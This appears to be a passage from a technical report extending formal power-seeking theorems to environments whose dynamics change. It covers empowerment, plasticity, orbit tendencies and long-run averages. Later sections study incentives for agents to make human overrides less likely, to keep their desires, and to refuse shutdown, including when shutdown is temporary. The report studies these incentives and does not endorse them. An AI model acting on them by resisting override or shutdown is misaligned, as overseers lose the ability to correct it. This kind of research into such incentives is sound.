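The second conjecture, F.210, replaces $|S_t|$ with the number of *all* states the agent can reach in exactly $t$ steps, including those it can also reach in some other number of steps. It applies only to deterministic environments with an absorbing (terminal) state. The thesis derives F.210 from F.209, but F.209 doesn't cover the additional states.

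F.210 is false as stated. Suppose the agent picks one of two states and must then alternate between them for ever. For an environment of this kind, Turner gives the POWER as

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E[\max\text{ of 2 draws}]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\min\text{ of 2 draws}]\Big).$$

With uniform rewards and $\gamma=\frac12$, this is 5/9. The conjectured bound at $t=1$ is 7/12, which is larger. We can satisfy the remaining condition by adding an absorbing state elsewhere in the environment.

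The conjecture still fails when the agent can reach the absorbing state. One counterexample adds a third option for the first move, a state that leads only to the absorbing one. For uniform rewards and small $\gamma$, POWER is then about $\frac34-\frac\gamma3$, while the conjecture requires at least $\frac34-\frac\gamma4$. The conjecture fails for the same reason that the upper bound is sometimes loose, which is that taking the best state now can commit the agent to a worse one later.

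### Empowerment

The number of reachable states is also the basis of an older measure of control called empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's next $n$ actions can carry about what it observes immediately afterwards. In a discrete, deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach, according to a 2014 survey by Salge and colleagues that Turner and colleagues quote. In the original example, the right hall has one bit of empowerment because the agent can choose between two rooms, and the left hall has none.

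Turner and colleagues object that empowerment's horizon $n$ is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. They also compare two environments with the same empowerment at every horizon. In one, the agent can choose its earlier and later states independently, while in the other the first choice determines the second. POWER is higher in the environment where the choices are independent.

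Drift makes the choice of horizon more important. In the example where $R_2$ closes and $L_2$ opens after $k$ steps, the right hall has one bit of empowerment at horizons up to $k$ and none at longer ones, while the left hall has none up to $k$ and one bit beyond. With $k=10$, empowerment is higher in the right hall at a horizon of ten steps and higher in the left hall at eleven.

Ji and colleagues avoid a fixed horizon by observing the agent's state at a random time, with the discount rate setting how far ahead that time tends to be. They also measure the influence of whole policies rather than fixed sequences of actions. Their analysis covers only fixed MDPs, but we can apply their definition to the example. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=10$, the left hall has about 0.76 bits of influence and the right hall about 0.05, compared with 0.99 for a hall with two permanent rooms. The left hall therefore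 offers more control by this measure, as it does by POWER.

Ji and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states, empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward function it doesn't know in advance. The result assumes a distribution of rewards that treats all directions alike. Without that assumption, an agent can have high empowerment and gain nothing from it. In continuous spaces, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow almost no adaptation. So the information-theoretic count, like the orbit count, indicates usefulness only when goals have some symmetry.

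When robots move through continuous space, their reachable states can be measured by volume instead of counted. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) study deterministic systems, where the standard definition makes empowerment infinite. Their alternative equals the logarithm of the volume of states that the robot can reach in a given time without a collision. They trained simulated drones on a navigation reward multiplied by a term based on this volume. The most cautious version succeeded on 99% of 100 maps, compared with 82% for drones trained on the ordinary reward, but took an average of 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle instead of 6.56.

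The horizon matters here too, because every sampled trajectory may end in a collision if it is too long, and the measure gives little information if it is too short. Daubt and Redder set it to the time the robot needs to stop from full speed. Their equations of motion don't change over time. If obstacles move on a known schedule, checking each point of a trajectory against their positions at that moment would make the volume time-respecting.

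### Control and learning

All these measures describe what an agent could do if it knew the schedule. An agent that doesn't know when doors open has to find out, and the places where it has the most control may not be where it can learn the most. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) studies this conflict. It defines plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Empowerment is how much the agent's actions influence its observations.

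They prove that, for matching intervals of time, the two add up to the total information that the actions and observations share, given what came before. Neither side can share more information than it can carry, so with $N_A$ actions from a set $\mathcal A$ and $N_O$ observations from a set $\mathcal O$,

$$\text{empowerment}+\text{plasticity}\;\le\;\min\{N_A\log|\mathcal A|,\;N_O\log|\mathcal O|\}.$$

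An agent whose empowerment reaches this limit has zero plasticity over the same intervals, and vice versa. The limit here comes from the paper's conservation law because the limit printed in its theorem counts one step too few per interval.

Their example is a mouse in a corridor of $n+1$ rooms, numbered from 0 on the left to $n$ on the right, each with a light and a lever. In room $i$, the lever controls the light with probability $i/n$, and otherwise a coin flip does. In room 0 the lever does nothing, so the mouse has no control over the light but receives the most new information from it. Each room further right gives the mouse more control and less new information, until in room $n$ it controls the light completely and learns nothing from it.

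Abel and colleagues then let the coin's bias change gradually. A mouse that stays at the far right can't find out how the bias is changing, while at the far left the light depends entirely on the coin. The far right would score higher on a measure of control alone. But if the mouse later needs to know the bias, staying there puts it at a disadvantage that the measure leaves out.

The closing and opening rooms involve no such conflict, because their schedule is known and nothing in them is random. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, since its observations could not have turned out differently. Where the conflict does exist, it applies only to matching intervals, so the mouse can spend some time on the left learning about the coin and then move right to use the lever.

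## Random, unknown and agent-caused changes

So far, the agent has known in advance when each room opens and closes. An environment can also change by chance, in ways the agent hasn't discovered, or because of what the agent or someone else does. Each kind of change alters the set of visit distributions that the theorems compare. The derivations and calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.

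### Regimes that switch by chance

Suppose the environment is always in one of finitely many regimes, and regime $m$ has its own transition function $T_m$. After each step, regime $m$ gives way to regime $m'$ with probability $Q(m'\mid m)$, whatever the agent does. If the agent can see the current regime, the pairs $(s,m)$ form a fixed, finite MDP:

$$\bar T\big((s',m')\mid(s,m),a\big)=T_m(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(m'\mid m).$$

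A policy now chooses an action for each state and regime. Its visit distribution over the original states is an average over all possible regime sequences. So a policy usually yields a mixture of states, even if every $T_m$ is deterministic.

*Markov Decision Processes Under External Temporal Processes* (Ayyagari and Dukkipati, 2023) studies a more general version, in which outside events disturb the transitions and the effects can last. For example, a cut in interest rates might affect share prices for months. Adding the whole history of events to the state gives a fixed MDP again, but with infinitely many dimensions. The paper shows that a limited stretch of recent history is nearly enough if the influence of old events fades fast enough that the bounds on it have a finite sum. If there are only $c$ possible events per step and only the last $h$ steps matter, $c^h$ regimes are enough.

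The symmetry argument for known drift also applies here if the same permutation works for every regime, because averaging over the sequences of regimes preserves the copy. The argument fails when different regimes need different permutations.

### A coin closes one of the rooms

In the one-room/two-room example, let both right-hand rooms stay open for the agent's first $k$ steps there. A fair coin then decides which of them closes for good, and the agent spends the rest of its time in the other. Going left still means staying in $L$. With $w=1-\gamma^k$ as before, and equal rewards in the halls, going right is worth

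$$w\max\{R_1,R_2\}+(1-w)\,\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}$$

per unit of discounted time in the rooms, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ now also stand for the rooms' rewards. The table uses $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=10$, so $w\approx0.096$. Each row covers two of the six assignments.

| Reward of $L$ | Rewards 10, 9, 0 | Rewards 10, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| highest | 10 against 4.93: left | 10 against 0.55: left |
| middle | 9 against 5.48: left | 1 against 5.48: right |
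| lowest | 0 against 9.55: right | 0 against 5.93: right |

Right starts with twice as many rooms, but only two of the six assignments of 10, 9 and 0 favour it. Four of the six assignments of 10, 1 and 0 favour right, so there is no orbit tendency in either direction.

For rewards $a>b>c$, the outcome depends on the two assignments that give $L$ the middle reward. Right wins these if

$$w>\frac{2b-a-c}{a-c},$$

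which for 10, 9 and 0 means $w>0.8$, or at least 161 steps before the coin toss at $\gamma=0.99$. A longer wait doesn't restore the tendency, though. However close $w$ is to 1, a middle reward close enough to the highest one still makes left optimal in four of the six assignments. The tendency also fails if the halls' rewards take part in the permutations. If one state has reward 1 and the others 0, right is better in three cases and left in two. If one state has reward 0 and the others 1, these numbers are reversed.

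The copy condition fails because no right-hand policy keeps the agent in a single room. Under each of the two best policies, the agent spends a share $(1+w)/2$ of its time in one room and the rest in the other, and no average of the two keeps it in one room all the time. After the coin lands, we can swap $L$ with whichever of $R_1$ and $R_2$ survives, but no single swap works for both outcomes. This is a small example of the irregular randomness that Turner and colleagues warned makes their similarity condition hard to meet.

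The exact tendency also fails when the coin is biased. Suppose $R_2$ closes with probability 0.999999 and $R_1$ closes otherwise. The tendency then fails only in orbits where the top two rewards differ by less than a millionth of the range between the highest and lowest rewards.

The weak orbit tendency held in the earlier example, where the agent knew that $R_2$ would be the room to close, but it fails here, where a coin flip determines which room closes. POWER is the same in both cases. With independent uniform rewards, the right hall's POWER and the probability that right is optimal both equal $\frac12+\frac w6$ in each example.

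### Choices that leave less to chance

The distribution of rewards can settle questions that the orbits leave open. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow assigns each complete way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies the agent. These numbers are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same mean.

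Under these assumptions, an agent with just two options that have different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either, however much each leaves to chance. With three or more options the odds can differ. Gallow assumes that each world includes a record of the agent's choice, so two options never lead to the same world. If the desires are also normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of option $A$ has standard deviation

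$$\sigma\,\lVert P_A\rVert=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent chooses $A$. The square root is 1 for an option with a certain outcome and $1/\sqrt n$ for one with $n$ equally likely outcomes. An option whose expected utility varies more is more likely to be the best of several (and the worst), so the agent is biased toward options that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, three options have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias has a limit, because with $n$ options each one has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$.

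The coin example fits the even-odds result if the closure comes at once ($w=0$), so that the agent has no choice on the right. The agent then compares one reward with the average of two others, and if its desires are symmetric around the mean, each side is equally likely to win. If the agent can choose for a few steps before the closure, the right side becomes slightly more likely to win. Without the symmetry, either side can be more likely to win, as the probabilities for $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=10$ show.

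| Distribution of each room's reward | Probability that right is optimal |
|---|---|
| normal | 0.518 |
| uniform | 0.516 |
| exponential (a few rooms much better than the rest) | 0.569 |
| exponential with the sign reversed (a few much worse) | 0.459 |

All four distributions treat the rooms alike, so they are symmetric in Tarsney's sense. The coin example therefore gives another pair of moves that no convergent notion of power can rank. Gallow's stronger assumption makes it possible to rank them, but only for agents whose desires are as likely to be far above average as far below it.

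Gallow also finds a bias toward options that allow more choices later. In one example, a different prize is on offer each day, and the agent can either take it and end the game, or wait. On the first day, the agent compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so it will probably wait. If its desires for the $n$ prizes are identically distributed, it takes the first with probability $1/n$. An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start is also likely to wait, because only one plan takes the first prize.

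An action can allow more choices without guaranteeing them. Gallow describes an agent that can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with normally distributed random desires will probably play, because stopping ends the game and playing may lead to many more decisions. This result depends on treating survival after two rounds as a different outcome from survival after three. If the agent cares only about whether it is alive or dead at the end, stopping is optimal whenever it prefers to live, which is half the time.

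### Randomness that does no harm

Noise that affects corresponding options alike preserves the tendency. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1% chance of falling through the floor of its room into an inescapable cellar shared by all the rooms. At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent spends about half of its discounted time in its chosen room and the rest in the cellar. Swapping $L$ with $R_1$ (and the halls with each other) still turns the left-hand option into a right-hand one. If the halls have equal reward, right is still optimal in four of the six assignments of three different room rewards. However, the noise reduces the right hall's advantage. With uniformly distributed rewards, its POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.584, while the left hall's stays at 0.5.

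The floors needn't fail at the same time. If $L$ and $R_1$ have separate floors that fail independently at the same rate, the permutation can swap the floors along with the rooms. The futures then have the same distribution, which is enough because visit distributions are averages over possible futures.

Randomness that never affects what the agent can do is harmless too. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, divide a state into three parts: one the agent can influence, one it can't influence but that affects how the first changes, and one that it can't influence and that doesn't affect the first. In the running example, these could be the agent's room, the regime and the weather outside. They prove that an agent can maximise its empowerment with policies that ignore the third part. They also added random noise to three simulated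 environments, including a maze and a kitchen, and the features the agents learned responded about a thousand times more strongly to the relevant parts of the state than to the noise.

Their theorem is about empowerment, but a similar result holds for the orbit tendency. If a permutation $\phi$ satisfies the copy condition without the weather, then the permutation that maps each pair $(x,e)$ of situation and weather to $(\phi(x),e)$ satisfies it with the weather included. This holds even for goals that depend on the weather, such as being in $R_1$ when it rains.

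### Changes the agent doesn't know about

An agent that doesn't know how its environment will change has to choose using its beliefs. Let it assign probability $\mu_i$ to the $i$th possible sequence of transition functions, and let $\mathbf f_i^\pi$ be the visit distribution of policy $\pi$ if that sequence is the true one. The policy may use everything the agent has observed so far. The agent then compares policies by the averages

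$$\bar{\mathbf f}^{\pi}=\sum_i\mu_i\,\mathbf f_i^{\pi}.$$

The theorems apply to sets of these averages as to any other lotteries. But they now describe what the agent will choose given its beliefs, which may not be best in the actual environment. An agent that wrongly believes $R_2$ will stay open goes right in four of six assignments, even if the door closes before it arrives.

Doubt about a room can have the same effect as a limited stay in it. Suppose the agent believes with probability $p$ that $R_2$ will be shut when it gets to the right hall, and that it can then go straight to $R_1$ instead. Its two right-hand options are

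$$\mathbf e_{R_1}\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)\,\mathbf e_{R_2}+p\,\mathbf e_{R_1}.$$

These match the options for a room that closes on schedule, with $w=1-p$. At $\gamma=0.99$, being 90% sure that $R_2$ is shut therefore has about the same effect on the first move as knowing that $R_2$ will close after ten steps. In both cases the weak tendency towards right still holds.

The time at which an agent learns something can also affect its best move. Suppose the agent in the coin example, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=10$, sees the result before its first move. For rewards of 10, 9 and 0, right is now optimal in two assignments and left in two. In the other two, where $L$ has the 9, the agent goes right if the room with the 10 survives and left otherwise. Without seeing the result first, it would have gone left in both. With uniform rewards, seeing the result early raises the expected value of the best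 first move from 0.654 to 0.671.

Even then, averaging over the two results doesn't guarantee a tendency. If two rooms have reward 1 and the third has reward 0, left is more often optimal in two of the three possible assignments. The weak tendency holds for each result of the coin separately, but the swap that proves it depends on the result.

The agent may be unable to observe the current regime. Ayyagari and Dukkipati cite earlier work by Hadoux and colleagues, in which the environment switches between hidden modes and the agent plans as in a partially observable problem. A standard way to handle such problems is to include the agent's beliefs in the state. There are usually infinitely many possible beliefs, and Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply their counting theorem to infinite partially observable problems.

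But if rewards depend only on the original, finite set of states, optimal agents still have the weak tendency under the same conditions as for known drift. The infinite number of possible beliefs is still a problem when rewards depend on the beliefs themselves.

### Changes the agent can cause

If the agent can influence how the environment changes, we can put the current transition function into the state. Let $i$ label the transition function in force, and let $Q(j\mid i,s,a)$ be the probability that $j$ replaces it after the agent takes action $a$ in $s$. Then

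$$\hat T\big((s',j)\mid(s,i),a\big)=T_i(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(j\mid i,s,a).$$

This model differs from the regime model only in that $Q$ depends on the state and action. With finitely many transition functions, the model is a fixed, finite MDP, so the published theorems apply to rewards for the combined states. For goals that depend only on the original states, we sum the visits over $i$ and check the copy condition on the totals.

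Control over later dynamics then counts as an option like any other. In the example where $R_2$ closes after $k$ steps, suppose the agent can first spend one step in a workshop off the right hall, at zero reward, and make a wedge that keeps both rooms open for good. Take $\gamma=0.99$, $k=10$, and rewards of 0.2 in $R_1$ and 0.8 in $R_2$. Without the wedge, the best the agent can do on the right is

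$$0.2+w(0.8-0.2)\approx0.257.$$

With the wedge, the agent loses one step and then stays in $R_2$, which is worth $0.99\times0.8=0.792$. If a coin flip determined which room closed, the value without the wedge would be 0.529, so the wedge would still be worth making.

Making the wedge is worthwhile whenever $R_2$'s reward is more than about 1.1% higher than $R_1$'s. With uniform rewards, the wedge raises the right hall's POWER from 0.516 to 0.663, almost the 0.667 of a hall whose two rooms never close. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, it makes going right first optimal in four of the six assignments, up from three. The full two-fold tendency doesn't return, because if $L$ has 9.95 and $R_2$ has 10, the agent would lose more from the extra step than it would gain by choosing $R_2$ over $L$. If making the wedge took no time, the right-hand options would again contain two copies of the left-hand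 one.

An agent might also change itself. Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its desires and choose between $a$ and $b$ later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. The agent may also care whether its desires change. Gallow shows that if the agent's desires are random, the probability that it prefers to keep them is above one half. The choice has the same structure as the one-room/two-room example, because changing leads to one outcome and keeping allows a choice of two. If the outcomes' values are independent and identically distributed, the probability is 2/3.

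People who can override an agent are another source of change that it might try to influence. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the possibility of an override lowers the expected success of almost any goal the agent treats as settled, so the agent benefits, other things being equal, from making an override less likely. Unlike Gallow's argument, this one doesn't depend on a distribution over goals. But it gives only the direction of the incentive, and Clark concedes that this can't predict behaviour without a magnitude. Using the wedge also has a downside, and whether the benefit outweighs it depends on the rewards. Clark also notes that the incentive can reverse for an agent that is uncertain about its own objective, because being corrected may help it.

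### Changes caused by other agents

To a single agent, everyone else's behaviour is part of the transition function. If another agent takes action $b$ in state $s$ at date $t$ with probability $\rho_t(b\mid s)$, the first agent faces

$$T_t(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b\rho_t(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The joint rule $T$ may be fixed, but $T_t$ changes as the other agent learns and may also change in response to what the first agent does or wants.

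Another agent could instead decide which right-hand room closes after ten steps. An ally closes whichever room gives the first agent less reward, and an opponent closes whichever gives it more. The table compares both cases with the scheduled closure and the coin flip at $\gamma=0.99$. Its last column assumes uniform rewards.

| Which right-hand room closes | Assignments of 10, 9, 0 favouring right | Assignments of 10, 1, 0 favouring right | POWER of the right hall |
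|---|---|---|---|
| always $R_2$ | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.516 |
| decided by a coin | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.516 |
| the better one (opponent) | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.365 |
| the worse one (ally) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.667 |

The ally restores the two-fold tendency towards right. The opponent produces a tendency towards left in both orbits shown, but not in every orbit (rewards of 10, 0.5 and 0 still favour right). In both cases, the transitions depend on the agent's reward function. The pairing proof doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that permuting the rewards leaves the available options unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli's more general counting theorem can still cover them if we check directly how the agent's choice changes with its rewards.

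An opponent that has to infer the agent's goal is less dangerous. Suppose it closes whichever room the agent has occupied for the first ten steps. The agent can wait in the worse room until that room closes, then spend the rest of its time in the better one. The right hall's POWER is now 0.635, and right is optimal in four of six assignments for both sets of rewards in the table.

Published work on POWER with several agents is limited. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, an online post by midco and TurnTrout (2021), extended the measure to games (TurnTrout is Turner's pen name). A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, lists a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, as a main result of that project. The project had only a partial result for games in which all players receive the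 same payoff, and a general link between scarcity and how well the players' goals align remained a hypothesis.

A simple version of the constant-sum argument shows that learning can make power scarce. Define a player's power as the best payoff it could get against the others' current strategies. This is at least the payoff it gets, so if the payoffs always add up to $c$, the players' powers add up to at least $c$. The total is exactly $c$ only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy. While the players are still making mistakes, the total can be higher, and two players can gain power at once. If learning brings them to equilibrium, the total falls to $c$, and any power one player gains in a shift to another equilibrium is lost by the others.

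In 2022, Harris extended POWER to a human and an AI system that share an environment, and tested it in small simulations. When the two had unrelated goals, they tended to compete for the same useful positions. To keep the definition manageable, Harris assumed that the AI learns much faster than the human, so the human's behaviour hardly changes while the AI adapts to it. Harris acknowledged that this makes the model useful for the limiting case, but not for the transient period when both are still adapting.

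Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others in the environment, but they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would take power away from other agents.

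## Long-run averages and shutdown when the dynamics never settle

Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 apply more widely than the other published results because a long-run average ignores the early timing differences that break the other propositions. They are also the most vulnerable to drift, because they compare recurrent state distributions (the long-run shares of time that policies spend in each state), which may not exist in an environment that never stops changing. Results in this section without a named source are derived here.

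In a fixed MDP, a stationary policy applies the same transition matrix $\mathbf T^\pi$ at every step, so its visit distribution is

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^\infty(\gamma\mathbf T^\pi)^t\mathbf e_s=(\mathbf I-\gamma\mathbf T^\pi)^{-1}\mathbf e_s.$$

Turner and colleagues use this formula to show that every entry is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, each entry stays between 0 and 1, and a bounded ratio of polynomials must approach a limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This argument no longer works under drift, because products of different matrices replace the powers of a single matrix.

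### Blocks that double in length

Suppose the environment keeps the agent in state $x$ for one step, then in $y$ for two, in $x$ for four, in $y$ for eight, and so on. After 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 steps, the agent has spent 1, 1, 5, 5, 21 and 21 of them in $x$. The share of time in $x$ is exactly 1/3 at the end of every $y$ block but approaches 2/3 at the ends of the $x$ blocks, so it never converges.

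Discounting doesn't remove the problem. For a bounded sequence of rewards, let $A_N$ be the average of the first $N$ and $D(\gamma)$ the discounted sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, recall the standard result that

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}A_N\;\le\;\liminf_{\gamma\to1}D(\gamma)\;\le\;\limsup_{\gamma\to1}D(\gamma)\;\le\;\limsup_{N\to\infty}A_N,$$

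where the lower and upper limits are the levels between which a quantity keeps swinging. They also recall the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, by which $A_N$ converges whenever $D(\gamma)$ does. The two limits therefore exist together or not at all.

For the doubling blocks, the discounted share of time in $x$ is

$$1-\gamma+\gamma^3-\gamma^7+\gamma^{15}-\cdots$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this discounted average keeps swinging between about 0.4973 and 0.5027, completing a cycle each time $1-\gamma$ shrinks by a factor of four. The swing is small because discounting spreads its weight smoothly over several blocks, and it is larger when the blocks grow faster. Bishop and colleagues show that with blocks of length $1!,2!,3!,\dots$, both the plain and discounted averages swing all the way between 0 and 1.

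With the doubling blocks in the one-room/two-room example, going left still means staying in $L$, while going right means alternating between $R_1$ and $R_2$, starting with one step in $R_1$. Suppose the halls have equal rewards, and $L$ is worth 5, $R_1$ 10 and $R_2$ 0. Per unit of discounted time in the rooms, left is worth 5 and right is worth between about 4.97 and 5.03 for a patient agent. The better move changes infinitely often as $\gamma$ approaches 1. By a 1968 result of Lippman, the order of two visit distributions by value can change at most 13 times in a fixed MDP with six states. Turner and colleagues use Lippman's result to prove that the probability of an action being optimal has a limit. In this environment, the optimal move for these rewards has no limit, so "the optimal move for a very patient agent" has no meaning for them.

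### When the limits return

If the changes stop at some date, the long run depends only on the final transition function and on where the agent can be when that function takes effect. There are again finitely many recurrent state distributions, and the weak tendency in Theorem 6.13 holds under its usual conditions. The result can differ from what the early dynamics suggest. In the earlier example where $R_2$ closes after $k$ steps and the agent moves to $R_1$ for good, both right-hand options end in $R_1$, so for an agent that maximises average reward, every orbit splits evenly between left and right, even if $k$ is a million.

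Long-run shares also exist when the changes repeat in a cycle, because the pairs of state and position in the cycle form a finite, fixed MDP. The same is true when regimes switch at random with fixed probabilities, if the agent can see the current regime. But a limit can exist without any tendency. If the environment moves the agent between $R_1$ and $R_2$ every ten steps, an agent that goes right spends half its time in each room. This is the same split that left no tendency in the earlier drifting example.

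Even if each transition function is in force for a stable share of the time, the agent's share of time in a given state may never settle. The doubling blocks are an example. They use only two transition functions, one that keeps the agent where it is and one that swaps $x$ and $y$. The first is in force for a share of the time that approaches 1 and the second for a share that approaches 0, yet the agent's share of time in $x$ never settles, because the effect of each swap lasts until another swap undoes it.

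Stable frequencies do suffice if the agent's position soon stops depending on where it started. If the policy depends only on the state and the regime, and the starting state's influence shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, then the agent's chance of being in each state depends almost entirely on the last few regimes. If every finite run of regimes also has a stable frequency, the share of time spent in each state converges. Permanent rooms violate the condition on the starting state's influence across the environment as a whole, since an agent that goes left stays in $L$ and its position always depends on that choice. The condition can still hold separately on each side of an irreversible choice.

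Change that keeps slowing is not enough either. *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning* (2020) considers a Markov chain whose transition matrix varies over time. Its coefficient of ergodicity is the largest distance between the next-step distributions from any two states. If this coefficient eventually stays below some number less than 1, and the step-to-step change in the matrix goes to zero, then the distribution over states stays close to the stationary distribution of the current matrix. The theorem does not require the matrices to converge, so that stationary distribution may never stop changing.

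For example, suppose that at date $t$ the agent moves to state $x$ with probability $\frac12+\frac16\sin(\ln t)$ and to state $y$ otherwise, regardless of its current state. The probability changes by at most about $1/(6t)$ per step, which meets the theorem's condition. The expected share of time in $x$ nevertheless keeps swinging between about 0.38 and 0.62, and the discounted share between about 0.41 and 0.59.

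### Worst-case and best-case averages

When a policy's average reward has no limit as the number of steps grows, we can use the average's lower limit as a worst case or its upper limit as a best case. Let $\mathbf d_N^\pi$ be the vector whose entries are the expected share of the first $N$ steps that policy $\pi$ spends in each state. The worst-case value of $\pi$ for rewards $\mathbf u$ is $\liminf_N\mathbf u^\top\mathbf d_N^\pi$, and the best-case value is $\limsup_N\mathbf u^\top\mathbf d_N^\pi$.

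With doubling blocks on the right, the choice between them can reverse an orbit's verdict.

| Rewards of the three rooms | Assignments favouring right, worst case | Assignments favouring right, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The middle row differs because right is worth 10/3 in the worst case and 20/3 in the best when $L$ has the 5.

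Even "worst case" is ambiguous, because it could mean the lower limit of the average or of the discounted value. With rewards of 10, 4 and 0, the worst-case average favours right in two assignments, but the worst-case discounted value favours it in four. Bishop and colleagues give a sequence for which the average and the discounted value both have an upper limit of 1, but the lower limit is 1/2 for the average and 3/4 for the discounted value.

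Fixed environments avoid this ambiguity when they have finitely many states. An agent can still make the average swing by alternating between two actions on a doubling schedule, but it gains nothing by doing so. Bishop and colleagues cite a proof by Feinberg that the best achievable value is the same under all four measures. They also show that this equality can fail with infinitely many states. Their counterexample is an MDP that has only one policy and whose state counts the steps. Adding the date to the state of a drifting environment can produce this kind of MDP.

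The pairing proof works with either substitute because it only requires that permuting the option and the rewards together leave the option's value unchanged; the value need not be a dot product. The copy condition must now hold for the whole sequence $\mathbf d_1^\pi,\mathbf d_2^\pi,\dots$, apart from differences that vanish as $N$ grows. For example, suppose that whichever room the agent chooses, the environment alternates it between that room and a common corridor in blocks that double in length. Swapping $L$ with $R_1$ still turns the left-hand option into a right-hand one, and right is optimal in four of the six assignments under both measures.

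However, there may be no best option. Suppose an agent can wait at zero reward or leave at date $t$, which takes it permanently to a room worth 1 with probability $1-1/(t+1)$ and to a room worth 0 otherwise. Leaving later always has a higher expected value, but never leaving is worth 0. There is a best date to leave at any discount rate below 1, but not without discounting. The undiscounted theorem therefore has to be stated in terms of the values that each set of options can approach, so "optimal for most reward functions" becomes "able to approach a higher value for most reward functions".

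The weaker convex-hull condition still works only for best-case averages. It requires that a mixture of options is never worth more than the best of them, but under worst-case averages a mixture can be worth more because it hedges between them. Let $B$ contain two options that follow the doubling schedule, one starting in $x$ and the other in $y$. Let $A$ contain one option that always divides its time evenly, which is the average of the two in $B$. With a reward of 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, each option in $B$ has a worst-case value of 1/3 and the option in $A$ has 1/2. Every reward function that distinguishes $x$ from $y$ strictly favours $A$, although the hull condition would imply a tendency towards $B$. If the agent can toss a coin between the options in $B$, that mixture also belongs to $B$ and $A$'s advantage disappears.

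### Permanent shutdown in a changing environment

Corollary 6.14 makes much weaker assumptions than Theorem 6.13. It assumes the agent can stay permanently in the shutdown state $x$ or in some other state $s'$, but everything else in the environment can change in any way. We can value the remaining options by worst-case averages, best-case averages or any other rule under which staying in a state permanently is worth that state's reward.

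If a reward function makes shutdown strictly best, then $R(x)$ exceeds the value of every alternative, including $R(s')$, the value of staying in $s'$. After we swap the rewards of $x$ and $s'$, staying in $s'$ has the old value $R(x)$ and shutdown has the old value $R(s')$, so staying in $s'$ is strictly better than shutdown, regardless of how the swap changes the other alternatives' values. The weak tendency away from shutdown therefore holds even when long-run shares don't exist for the other options.

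With $n$ lasting alternatives $s_1,\dots,s_n$, we can swap $x$ with each one. The resulting reward functions are all distinct, because the $i$th swap gives $s_i$ the strictly highest reward among shutdown and the lasting alternatives. Therefore, at most $1/(n+1)$ of any orbit can strictly favour shutdown. This bound holds under any drift elsewhere, as long as the agent can be sure of reaching the alternatives and they remain permanent.

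The argument does require shutdown to be permanent, as it is when a terminal state represents it. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from this case that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But people also switch machines off for repairs and then restart them. While a machine is off, its state may have no exit under the current transition function, even though the operators will add one later.

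### Shutdown that ends

Suppose shutdown lasts $k$ steps, after which the agent chooses freely among $n$ lasting states. Let $r$ be the reward of the shutdown state, $M$ the best reward among the lasting states, and $w=1-\gamma^k$ the share of discounted time spent shut down. If the agent refuses, it can go to the best lasting state at once. Per unit of discounted time,

$$\text{accepting is worth }\;wr+(1-w)M,\qquad\text{refusing is worth }\;M.$$

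Refusing shutdown gains the agent $w(M-r)$. At every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the sign of this gain depends only on whether $r$ is larger than $M$. If the $n+1$ rewards are all different, shutdown has the highest reward in exactly $1/(n+1)$ of their permutations, whether shutdown lasts one step or a million. But the gain from refusing shrinks as $w$ shrinks.

The next table shows a ten-step shutdown with two lasting states. The last column assumes independent uniform rewards, for which $M-r$ averages 1/6.

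| Discount rate | Permutations strictly favouring shutdown | Permutations strictly favouring refusal | Average gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.109 |
| 0.99 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.016 |
| 0.999 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.0017 |
| 0.9999 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.00017 |
| average reward | none | none | 0 |

In the average-reward limit, accepting and refusing shutdown are equally good under every reward function, because the agent can't stay in the shutdown state and both choices lead to the same recurrent state distributions. Corollary 6.14 therefore doesn't imply a tendency to refuse shutdown.

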